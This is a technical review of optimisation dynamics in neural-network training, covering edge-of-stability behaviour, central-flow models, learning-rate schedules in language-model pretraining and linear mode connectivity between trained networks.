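They also derive a limit that anyone could calculate before training. Suppose L weights multiply an input one after another and their product should equal a positive number ρ. Gradient descent from a random start can converge to a correct solution only if

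η ≤ 2 / (L ρ^(2(L−1)/L))

For ρ = 4, this gives 0.25 with two weights and about 0.105 with three. A higher learning rate rules out convergence to a correct solution, but the formula doesn't predict what happens instead. Nar and Sastry leave open whether their results apply to stochastic or adaptive methods.

The 83-weight iris classifier of Danovski and colleagues behaved more erratically at high learning rates. At η = 1, the loss still fell close to zero, but not smoothly. Early in training, copies of the network with slightly different weights moved apart exponentially, with an average Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33, or a tenfold increase in distance every seven steps. Later, the distances often oscillated with a short period, as they would if the weights had entered a cycle. The early separation is weak evidence for a chaotic attractor because it occurred on the way to the final state.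 The average also leaves out about a tenth of the starts, because Danovski and colleagues discarded those with a poor exponential fit or a very small exponent.

At η = 5 the loss switched between a nearly regular period-three pattern and irregular stretches. A few weights seemed to cause the irregularity. In the irregular stretches, Danovski and colleagues found that training was sensitive to small changes from some starting points, but for many others the evidence was not statistically significant. The loss was so high that they doubted whether the network was learning at all.

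These experiments show that training can cycle, and suggest that it can be chaotic, in networks with 40 or 83 adjustable weights. They do not show how the tens of millions of weights in ResNet-101 move. Chaudhari and Soatto argue in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* that the most likely paths of deep networks trained with SGD resemble closed loops instead of random jitter around a stationary point. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are compatible with such loops, but equally with jitter over a wide region or a slow drift, because a gradient norm does not measure the shape of the path.

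### How language-model pretraining ends

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers usually pass over most of the text only once or a few times, lower the learning rate on a schedule, and stop when they have used their computing budget, whether or not the gradient has vanished. The common cosine schedule requires them to fix the number of steps in advance. The model also cannot fit the text perfectly, because a phrase like "I am" can continue in many ways. Random batches would therefore keep the weights moving even at a minimum of the average loss.

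An alternative schedule, warmup-stable-decay, raises the learning rate over a short period, holds it constant for as long as developers choose, and lowers it quickly at the end. This produces an unusual loss curve that stays high during the constant phase and then drops sharply. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the curve by supposing that the loss landscape resembles a river valley. The river is a curve in weight space along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and all the other directions are steep hillsides.

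Their simplest example is the loss ½γx² − y, where γ is a large curvature. The river is the line x = 0, and the loss falls without limit as y increases. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηγ and adds η to y. With noise in the x direction, the weights bounce between the hillsides, which raises the average loss by an amount roughly proportional to η.

Suppose the bouncing adds 20η to the loss, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, a hundred steps down the river lower the loss by 10 while the bouncing raises it by 2, for a net drop of 8. At η = 0.01, the same number of steps gives a net drop of only 0.8. If the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after the first hundred steps, the bouncing soon adds only 0.2 instead of 2, so the loss quickly drops by 1.8. This sharp drop at the end therefore reveals progress that the weights had mostly made already.

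Wen and colleagues prove similar behaviour for a broader class of losses, but under strong assumptions. The river must be one-dimensional, and for SGD it must also be straight, with no noise along it. They also assume that the size of the gradient near the river never falls below some positive value. They therefore assume, rather than prove, that the weights have not reached a stationary point.

To test this picture, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it should if the two points lie on opposite hillsides. When they instead lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line. Both results fit a river valley, but they would also fit weights bouncing around one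 isolated minimum.

These two possibilities are easier to tell apart when training continues. Around an isolated minimum, a longer phase at a constant learning rate would bring no lasting gain. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and lowered the learning rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, returning to the full rate after each of the first two stops. At every stop, the loss was within 0.006 of the loss from a separate run with a cosine schedule tuned for that budget. The models thus kept pace with runs planned for larger budgets, and their weights did not stay where they were at 50 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which confining SGD to the sharpest directions of the Hessian slowed progress, as the river account would predict.

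Wen and colleagues trace the valley to differences in how predictable words are. In an artificial language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and a simple model learns to predict the name from the city. At the minimum, the total curvature of a city's part of the loss is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. This is close to 0 if nearly everyone has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common, so the valley's flat directions come from predictable cities and its steep directions from varied ones. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on such data, lowering the learning rate helped most with the varied cities, though the correlation was a moderate 0.388. On the predictable cities, the model did slightly worse than one trained at a constant rate. These results make the explanation plausible for real text, where predictability also varies, but an artificial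 language of names leaves out most of what a language model has to learn.

On the river-valley account, "attractor" is partly right. In the example without noise, the line x = 0 is an attractor if η is below 2/γ. But the weights keep moving along that line, and how far they get depends on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Predicting where training will end therefore also requires knowing the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps.

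The schedule also affects what further training can achieve. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, some with a cosine schedule and some with a mostly constant rate, and then trained them on another 50 billion. The models that started with the mostly constant rate reached a lower loss whichever schedule followed, although the two schedules can produce similar losses in a single run. In all these runs the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so the weights were still changing when training ended. There is no good evidence that the final weights of such a run are an attractor.

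## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

The weights do not settle even without random batches. When a network is trained with the exact gradient, its sharpness usually climbs to 2/η, the limit above which a minimum stops attracting. The sharpness then stays near that value while the weights oscillate and the loss keeps falling. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* documented this pattern in a range of networks. The limit depends only on the learning rate, so researchers can calculate it before training starts.

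### Sharpness climbs to a known level

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so a learning rate that is safe at one point on it is safe at every point. In a network, the sharpness changes as the weights move. One of the 2021 experiments trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, using squared error as the loss. The learning rate was 2/600, small enough that the sharpness stayed below the threshold of 600 until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. The sharpness dipped briefly at the beginning and then rose for the rest of training, a tendency called progressive sharpening. In a larger image network, trained with steps small enough to imitate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold along that whole path would require a learning rate under about 0.0009.

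At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness therefore reaches 2/η partway through training, then stops rising and hovers at or just above that threshold. On a parabola, the weights would diverge at this point, but here the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling over longer stretches. Small learning rates avoid the oscillation but need more steps. In one comparison, a rate low enough to stay below the threshold needed 3,700 steps, while a larger one needed 1,000.

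Changing the learning rate in the middle of a run tests whether it limits the sharpness. The experimenters trained the network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new threshold, 300. So the learning rate, rather than a lack of sharper regions in the landscape, had been limiting the sharpness at the first plateau. Momentum provides a second test because it changes the threshold. For the standard form of momentum with fraction β, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there too.

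With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training, because the loss curves less as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. Sharpness also rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, where it may never reach the threshold.

### One run, step by step

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows one training run closely. The run trained a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200.

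For about 2,900 steps, the sharpness rose towards 200 and gradient descent stayed close to the path of gradient flow. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to jump from side to side along the sharpest direction, the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. At first the jumps were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but each was larger than the last, and eventually the loss rose.

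But the run did not diverge. The sharpness dropped quickly to below 200, the jumps shrank, and the loss resumed its fall. Then the sharpness crept up again and the cycle repeated. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated in two directions at once, and later in three.

### Why the oscillation lowers the sharpness

*Self-stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) explains why the sharpness drops just when the oscillation risks making training diverge. The explanation uses a term that the usual quadratic approximation of the loss leaves out.

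Let c be the centre of the oscillation, u the unit vector in the sharpest direction and S(c) the sharpness at the centre. The weights are at c + xu, where x changes sign at nearly every step. Along the sharpest direction, the loss is approximately

L(c + xu) ≈ L(c) + x u·∇L(c) + ½x² S(c)

A parabola would have a constant S, but here S depends on where the centre is. To find the gradient at c + xu, we can differentiate this expression with respect to c while keeping x and u fixed:

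∇L(c + xu) ≈ ∇L(c) + xS u + ½x² ∇S(c)

The last term consists of third derivatives of the loss, because S is itself a second derivative. Gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by −η, so each step has three parts:

- −η∇L(c) moves the weights downhill, as gradient flow would.
- −ηxS u produces the oscillation. When S equals 2/η, it is exactly −2x u, which takes the weights from x to −x.
- −η(x²/2)∇S(c) moves the weights in the direction in which sharpness falls fastest.

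The oscillating part of the gradient changes sign with x, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The part that lowers sharpness depends on x², so it points the same way on both sides of the valley and accumulates. It is negligible while x is small, but a tenfold larger oscillation makes it a hundred times stronger. This explains the sudden drops in the Vision Transformer's sharpness. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, the part that lowers sharpness becomes negligible again, and progressive sharpening resumes.

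A thermostat works similarly, turning the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The stable value therefore results from the interaction between the landscape and the learning rate, and the weights can move a long way while the sharpness stays near 200.

### The central flow

The individual jumps are hard to predict. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, the oscillations affect one another and are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over the oscillations and track only their centre, which follows a smooth path they call the central flow.

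Suppose there is one oscillating direction. Over a short stretch of training, x averages to zero, but x² has a positive average, σ². Averaging the three parts of the step removes the oscillating one and leaves

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w is now the centre and one unit of time is one step. The only unknown is σ². To find it, Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Under this flow the sharpness changes at the rate

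dS/dt = −η ∇S·∇L − ½ησ² |∇S|²

The first term is the progressive sharpening that gradient flow would cause, and the second is the reduction due to the oscillation. They cancel when

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / |∇S|²

The sharpness therefore stays constant at only one strength of oscillation. If the formula gives a negative number, gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, so σ² is zero and the weights leave the edge of stability. When the weights oscillate in several directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it.

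Putting σ² back into the flow removes from ∇L exactly the part that would change the sharpness. The centre then moves downhill along the boundary of the region of weight space where sharpness is at most 2/η. A larger learning rate makes the centre move faster but shrinks this region, so changing η can alter the route as well as the speed.

The central flow also explains the uneven loss curve. The loss at the centre of the valley never rises, but bouncing between the sides adds extra loss, as in the river-valley account. With one oscillating direction, this extra loss averages σ²/η. The gradient is also larger on the sides. At the edge of stability, an oscillation of size x adds a gradient of norm 2x/η, so at η = 0.01 a swing of only 0.0025 to either side adds 0.5. The gradient can therefore stay large while the centre moves slowly. This may be part of what Zhang and colleagues measured in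 ResNet-101, although they trained on random batches, which the theory doesn't cover.

### How accurate its predictions are

To test the central flow, Cohen and colleagues ran it alongside gradient descent from the same starting weights. They trained three architectures to classify CIFAR-10 images and three to sort sequences. Each was trained with squared error and, separately, with cross-entropy.

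In the Vision Transformer run, the weights under gradient descent stayed close to the central flow, while gradient flow drifted steadily away from them. Just after step 2,900, the central flow was briefly less accurate than gradient flow because it starts limiting the sharpness immediately, whereas gradient descent does so only once its oscillations have grown. The central flow also predicted the average loss, the average squared gradient and the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even where the individual swings looked erratic. Results in the other settings were generally similar. The main text shows the results as plots of nearly coinciding curves and gives no overall measure of error.

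These predictions are demanding because the flow has no constants fitted to the run. But Cohen and colleagues impose the limit of 2/η on the sharpness rather than derive it, so the flow's success cannot explain why the limit holds. The evidence on that question comes from the self-stabilisation argument.

The central flow matches gradient descent less closely as the learning rate grows, and at very large rates gradient descent sometimes diverges mid-training, which the flow never does. Large spikes in the gradient can push the weights off the predicted path. In some networks, fourth and higher derivatives of the loss matter, so the flow misjudges the size of the oscillation and its errors build up. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and Cohen and colleagues cannot explain why.

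ReLU is also a problem for the central flow, because the derivation needs third derivatives, which do not exist at ReLU's kinks. When Cohen and colleagues gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU, the flow became less accurate. They also had to keep the networks small, since every step of the flow requires computing the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and the gradients of their eigenvalues. Other researchers have seen the edge of stability in larger networks, but checking the central flow there still takes too much computation.

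### A worked example with two weights

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, asks under what conditions gradient descent really approaches the central flow. His simplest example has the loss

f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² + ε(−x − y)

where ε is a small number. The first term makes a steep valley along the line x = 0, and the second tilts its floor so that the loss falls as y grows. The curvature across the valley floor is y itself, so moving down the valley means moving into sharper territory. Progressive sharpening is built in.

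With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, gradient descent gives

new x = x − 0.3(yx + 1.5x² − 0.01)

new y = y + 0.003 − 0.15x²

While x is tiny, y climbs by 0.003 per step. Once y passes the threshold of 2/0.3, or about 6.67, the swings in x grow. At y = 6.9, for example, a small x changes sign and grows by about 7% at each step. As the swings grow, the term −0.15x² slows the climb in y. It cancels the 0.003 when x is about 0.14, and when x is 0.2, y falls by 0.003 per step. After some overshooting, y stops at about 6.67 and x alternates between roughly 0.14 and −0.14. The central flow predicts swings of the same size, because its formula gives σ² = 2ε = 0.02, or σ ≈ 0.14.

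This loss has no minimum. It keeps decreasing along the valley floor, and gradient flow would follow the floor forever. But gradient descent ends in an attractor, a two-step cycle that exists only because the steps have a finite size. If we cut the learning rate to 0.2, the threshold rises to 10, the oscillation dies out within a few steps, and y starts increasing again. The loss drops quickly at first because the oscillation had been adding about 0.067 to it. After the cut, the example behaves much like the networks in the 2021 experiment.

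Three motions take place at different speeds. The fast one is the jump across the valley, which happens at every step. The intermediate one is self-stabilisation, in which the oscillation and the sharpness rise and fall in turn, rather like the numbers of predators and prey. The slow one is the movement along the valley, which the central flow describes. The smaller ε is, the further apart they are:

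| Motion | Steps at ε = 0.01 | Steps at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| x changes sign | 1 | 1 |
| One small self-stabilisation cycle | about 150 | about 1,500 |
| y climbs by 1, below the threshold | about 330 | about 33,000 |

The cycle takes time proportional to 1/√ε, and the climb takes time proportional to 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the oscillation also shrinks, and gradient descent approaches the central flow. Berthier derives the same result for valleys with any number of steep and flat directions. He uses the method of multiple scales, a standard technique that treats the three speeds as separate time variables and matches terms of the same size. The method does not bound the error, so he describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also assumes that, in the limit, the sharpness does not exceed 2/η.

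That assumption can fail without the small term −εx, which keeps x slightly away from zero so that the oscillation has something to grow from. When the term is removed, x shrinks almost to nothing during the stable phase. In one such run, with ε = 0.03, y then climbed far past the threshold before x oscillated noticeably, and the eventual correction was so large that the weights diverged. Real training probably has enough small disturbances to prevent this, but the example shows that the threshold alone does not guarantee stability.

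Berthier also analyses whether the oscillation settles. With one steep direction, the self-stabilisation cycle can fade until only a steady jump from side to side remains, as in the example. Whether it fades depends on the shape of the valley. The cycles would grow if the x in the factor (y + x) had a coefficient below about 0.47. In neural networks they seem to fade, and nobody knows why. With two or more steep directions, there is generally no steady oscillation that balances sharpening in all of them, so the fluctuations persist. Berthier saw this in a small image network, where the fluctuations faded until a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and then settled at a larger size.

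### Rod Flow, Edge Flow and bifurcations

The central flow averages over both the jumps and the self-stabilisation cycles. Several models from 2026 average over only the jumps and are intended to follow the cycles too.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive weight settings as the ends of a rod. It tracks the rod's midpoint and its extent, meaning its length and direction without regard to which end comes first. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. This rule follows exactly from gradient descent and remains usable where an expansion around the centre breaks down. For example, a single weight with the loss 5w² − ¼w⁴ has curvature 10 at its minimum, w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.21, the stability threshold is about 9.52, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum. But curvature decreases with distance from 0, and the weight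 can alternate between about 0.69 and −0.69. Rod Flow gives exactly this cycle, while the central flow's formula gives no answer because the gradient of sharpness at the centre is zero by symmetry.

On real networks the advantage is less clear. Regis and Chewi compared the two models on three small networks. Rod Flow followed gradient descent more closely than the other model on a convolutional network, but somewhat less closely on a fully connected network and a transformer. They started both models only after gradient descent had reached a steady oscillation, so the comparison leaves out the turbulent period when the sharpness first crosses the threshold. They also acknowledge that no smooth path can follow the sudden gradient spikes of large networks.

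Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, aims at precisely that turbulent stretch. His model tracks the centre, the direction of oscillation and its size x. The centre moves as in Rod Flow, and the direction turns towards the sharpest one. The size obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

with time measured so that one training step lasts η. The oscillation therefore grows when sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below. The sharpness settles near 2/η as a result of these equations, whereas the central flow imposes that value. One step of the simplest numerical version costs about three times as much as a step of gradient descent, far less than the central flow. In a Vision Transformer run, it reproduced the first spikes in the loss and the overshooting of the sharpness.

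Edge Flow needs a small initial oscillation, which represents rounding errors and other disturbances. A larger initial oscillation makes self-stabilisation begin sooner. Marion does not claim that the derivation is universal and notes that it would fail for a purely quadratic loss. The model also simplifies the common case in which several eigenvalues are at the threshold together, because it has only one direction of oscillation.

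Berthier compared these models on his two-weight example and found that Rod Flow can miss the start of the edge of stability, as Marion had already pointed out. More generally, the newer models produce self-stabilisation cycles, but often with the wrong size or timing. He thinks this is why they follow gradient descent only slightly better than the central flow does. The central flow is the simplest account of where the weights go over a long stretch, while Edge Flow is more useful for studying why the loss spikes when the oscillation begins.

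Bifurcation accounts start from the minima instead of the moving centre and describe the period-doubling that can occur when a minimum's sharpness passes 2/η. In the example with 5w² − ¼w⁴, the two-step cycle starts with size zero and grows like the square root of the excess sharpness. Gan's framework for minima at the threshold belongs to this family, as does *Dynamics of gradient descent with large step size near a manifold of flat minima* (2026), by MacDonald and Vidal. According to Berthier, they show that the oscillation drives the weights along a valley of minima towards lower sharpness, and they analyse the bifurcation in the direction across the valley.

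Accounts based on bifurcation theory can give exact results near a minimum. But in a valley with a level floor, nothing pushes the weights back towards sharper minima, so the oscillation lowers the sharpness once and then disappears. For the sharpness to stay near 2/η for a long time, the valley floor must slope in a direction that keeps raising it. Most of a training run takes place on such slopes, so bifurcation theory explains how an oscillation starts or stops better than it explains the whole path.

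### Why does the sharpness rise?

None of these models explains progressive sharpening. The 2021 experiments showed that it happens regularly but did not find a cause, and Regis and Chewi still called the mechanism unexplained in 2026. Berthier's example assumes a valley that grows steeper downstream, and the central flow takes ∇S and ∇L from the actual network at each moment. Berthier mentions the river-valley analysis by Wen and colleagues as a first approach to why networks have sharp valleys at all. That analysis links steep directions to unpredictable data, but this link does not by itself show why curvature should increase during training.

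The gap limits what researchers can predict from the theory. If the sharpness reaches 2/η, it will probably stay near that value. But researchers still have to train a new network, or follow its gradient flow, to find out whether its sharpness will reach 2/η and after how many steps. With a small learning rate or an easy task, the sharpness may stay below 2/η throughout training.

### Random batches and adaptive methods

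With random batches, the sharpness does not level off at 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* notes that larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower, and suggests that SGD may have its own version of the edge of stability, defined by another quantity. The two examples with curvatures 1 and 19 show why the sharpness of the full loss need not be the right measure for SGD, since their shared minimum attracted gradient descent but repelled SGD.

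Batch noise can also lower curvature, and Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that SGD lowers it more than full-batch training does. They do not know whether a central flow exists for SGD. Randomness could send runs from the same starting point along different paths, with no single central path. They suggest that even then, an equation might predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it could not predict the weights.

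More is known about adaptive methods when the gradient is exact. RMSProp keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and sets that weight's learning rate to η/√ν. Adam, the standard choice for language models, adds momentum. For a single weight with curvature S, the effective sharpness is ηS/√ν, and its threshold is 2. Cohen and colleagues report that under RMSProp the effective sharpness, too, rises to its threshold and hovers there.

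Unlike gradient descent, RMSProp reaches the edge of stability even on a parabola. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink, so ν shrinks and the effective learning rate, η/√ν, grows until the weight overshoots. With S = 10, the weight can end up alternating between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient then has size 5η, so √ν is also 5η and the effective learning rate is 0.2, which equals 2/S. Doubling η doubles the size of the oscillation but leaves the effective rate at 0.2. On a network, the oscillation also lowers the curvature, as in gradient descent.

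Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp and found it somewhat less accurate than the one for gradient descent. They also switched off the part of the flow that lowers curvature, which would be difficult to do in RMSProp itself. The weights then moved into sharper regions, RMSProp's steps became smaller, and the loss fell more slowly, so steering away from sharp regions speeds up training with this method. Earlier work had described similar oscillations in Adam, but the central flow does not yet include momentum or random batches, and almost all language-model training uses both.

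Even where they work well, these models predict weights, loss and curvature, but not which abilities a network will acquire. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box. Their theory shows how the learning rate limits sharpness, but not how that limit affects what the network learns. Whether lower sharpness improves performance on new data is a separate dispute. The central flow can reproduce a network's answer to a particular test image, because the weights determine the answer, but it has to follow the whole path on the actual loss, which takes much more computation than training the network. The sharpness curve alone would not be enough to tell when the network will first sort a sequence correctly.

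## Copies of one network separated during training

With random batches, nobody knows whether runs from the same start share a central path, but we can compare where they end. Suppose we train a network for a while, copy it, and finish training both copies on the same data in different orders. In several image classifiers, if the network is copied after a certain point, often within the first fifth of training, the order no longer affects which region of the loss landscape the copies reach. The experiments test whether the copies end in a linearly connected region, which is not the same as a basin of attraction, although the result resembles early commitment to one.

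### The copying experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network to step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and random alterations of the images. They then measured the share of images the network misclassified at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. At the midpoint of this line, each weight is the average of its two final values.

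The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. Suppose the copies misclassify 8% and 10% of the test images, and the worst network between them misclassifies 35%. The barrier is then 35 − 9 = 26 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as no barrier, so they would call the copies linearly connected if the worst network misclassified only 10.5%, a barrier of 1.5 points. A loss barrier is calculated the same way, with loss in place of error.

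They repeated the experiment for many values of k, with three starting points and three pairs of data orders for each:

| Network | Images | No barrier if copied from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

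When they copied the four larger networks at the start, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing.

Copies made later in training have less time to move apart, and copies made after the last step are identical, so the barrier has to vanish eventually. To check whether the shorter time explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for the full number of steps after separation, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

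The table uses errors on test images, but the loss landscape depends on the training images. When error is measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any value of k tested. The evidence that the region is fixed early is therefore much stronger for the two CIFAR-10 networks than for the two large ones.

### Low-loss paths around a barrier

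Two solutions can lie in the same valley even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the weights could move along the curve of minima from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) without raising the loss. The straight line between these points leaves the curve, and at its midpoint, (2.5, 0.625), the loss is 0.158. The point (2, ½) lies between them on the curve, and its barrier to each is only 0.008. With a cutoff of 0.01, (2, ½) would be linearly connected to both points, although they are not linearly connected to each other. Linear connection therefore need not divide the solutions into separate groups.

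Similar detours exist in large networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random starts and looked for a path between them made of two straight segments. They positioned the bend by gradient descent, moving it at each step to lower the loss at a random point on the path. On the straight line between the two networks, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% for VGG-16, no better than guessing among ten classes, and 80% and 66% for two kinds of ResNet. Along the paths with a single bend, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant.

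In the same year, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues found such paths with a method from chemistry (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018). They placed a chain of networks between two trained networks and reduced each one's loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it could not slide towards either end. For one 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.0008 at the ends and 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 before training. The barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, where the loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and its test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. A better search might find lower paths.

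Networks on the same path can differ in the function they compute, not only in their weights. Draxler and colleagues report that, in their deep networks, the sets of images misclassified by the two end networks overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end network with those of a network partway along the path. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, this reduced the error as much as averaging the predictions of the two end networks did.

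Draxler and colleagues suggest that the paths exist because large networks have spare units. Their example swaps the roles of two hidden units with the help of a third, and the same idea works for the loss ½(ab − 1)². The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of the curve, and any path between them has to cross a = 0, where the loss is ½. That is a real barrier. Now add a second hidden unit, so that the network multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, with a₂ = b₂ = 0 at first. The first unit can then change sign without any loss:

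1. Raise a₂ to 1. This has no effect while b₂ is 0.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1, so that the second unit takes over.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1. This has no effect while b₁ is 0.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering b₂ from 1 to 0, so that the first unit takes over again.
5. Return a₂ to 0.

The explanation fits later evidence that barriers persist when networks lack capacity. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of models and found high barriers even along curved paths when the networks were small or the training data were poor. With enough capacity, the low-loss region has many dimensions. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional surfaces of low loss that connect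 many independently trained networks.

All these methods search for a path between two known endpoints. Nothing makes gradient descent follow that path once it has reached one of them. So we can use the paths to study the shape of the landscape, but not to determine which starting points lead to which solutions.

### Reordering the hidden units

Some barriers exist only because two networks have the same hidden units in a different order. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. A second network with incoming weights −1 and 1 computes the same function. But if we average the weights of the two networks, both incoming weights become 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Swapping the units of the second network makes it identical to the first, which removes the barrier.

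Larger networks have far more such orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer. They test a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions found by SGD would have no barriers between them if we suitably reordered their units. If the conjecture is right, most of the apparently separate valleys are reordered copies of the same valley.

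Nobody can try every ordering, so Ainsworth and colleagues used three methods to match the units of two networks. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the training images. The second pairs units with similar weights, one layer at a time, and repeats until nothing changes. The third adjusts the ordering to lower the loss of the network halfway between the two, and it works best but takes far more computation. With these methods they found the first pair of independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier between them.

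Reordering units did not remove the barrier between ResNets trained on ImageNet or between thin networks. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider ImageNet models would have lower barriers. The connection appeared only gradually during training and was hard to find near the start. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a connection, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because SGD didn't produce those solutions.

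Even when matching succeeds, the solutions may not all lie in one valley. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the experiments match networks in pairs. Network A may need one ordering to connect to B and another to connect to C, but a shared valley would require one ordering that works for all of them at once. The barriers among three networks shrank as the networks became wider, so a common ordering may be possible for very wide ones. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a family of linear networks, reordering connects otherwise disconnected parts of the set of perfect solutions.

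The evidence for transformers is weaker. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) applied weight matching to pairs of fine-tuned image transformers and pairs of BERT language models. Weight matching left every unit in place, even when there was a barrier between the two models. But both models in each pair started from the same pretrained weights, so this result does not show whether reordering units can connect transformers trained from different random starts. A better method might also find a useful ordering where weight matching did not.

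### How small a change can separate two copies

Frankle and colleagues trained the copies on different batches at every step after the split, so their experiment cannot show how large a disturbance is needed to separate them. Kwok and colleagues disturbed one copy once, then trained both on the same batches with all hardware randomness switched off. Without the disturbance, the two copies stayed identical until the end of training.

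Changing the initial weights of a ResNet-20 by 0.01% of their scale was enough to produce a large loss barrier at the end of training on CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight by an amount this small was also enough, although the change is smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same changes led to much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

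A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each reduced the sensitivity at the start of training, but even together they did not remove it. The effect of batch size is unclear, because the paper's main text associates larger batches with more stability while its appendix associates them with higher barriers.

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although their paper's title suggests chaos. The growth curves were nearly the same for small and large disturbances, whereas the linear approximation behind the Lyapunov exponent predicts a distance proportional to the initial disturbance. Danovski and colleagues did see exponential separation, but in their tiny iris classifier at a high learning rate.

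Weight matching did not lower the barriers between the ResNet copies. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order. Their measurements of the networks' internal activity support this, since copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in how they processed images. However, they stopped training when the loss was still around 0.13, so the barriers are between networks that had not finished converging.

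### Pretrained networks

Copies of a vision network are much harder to separate during fine-tuning than during training from random weights. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10, disturbing one by up to 1% of the initial weight scale. The loss barrier between the copies rounded to 0.00 in every case, even when the disturbance came at the very beginning of fine-tuning. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01. Similar disturbances to a ResNet-50 trained from random weights produced large barriers.

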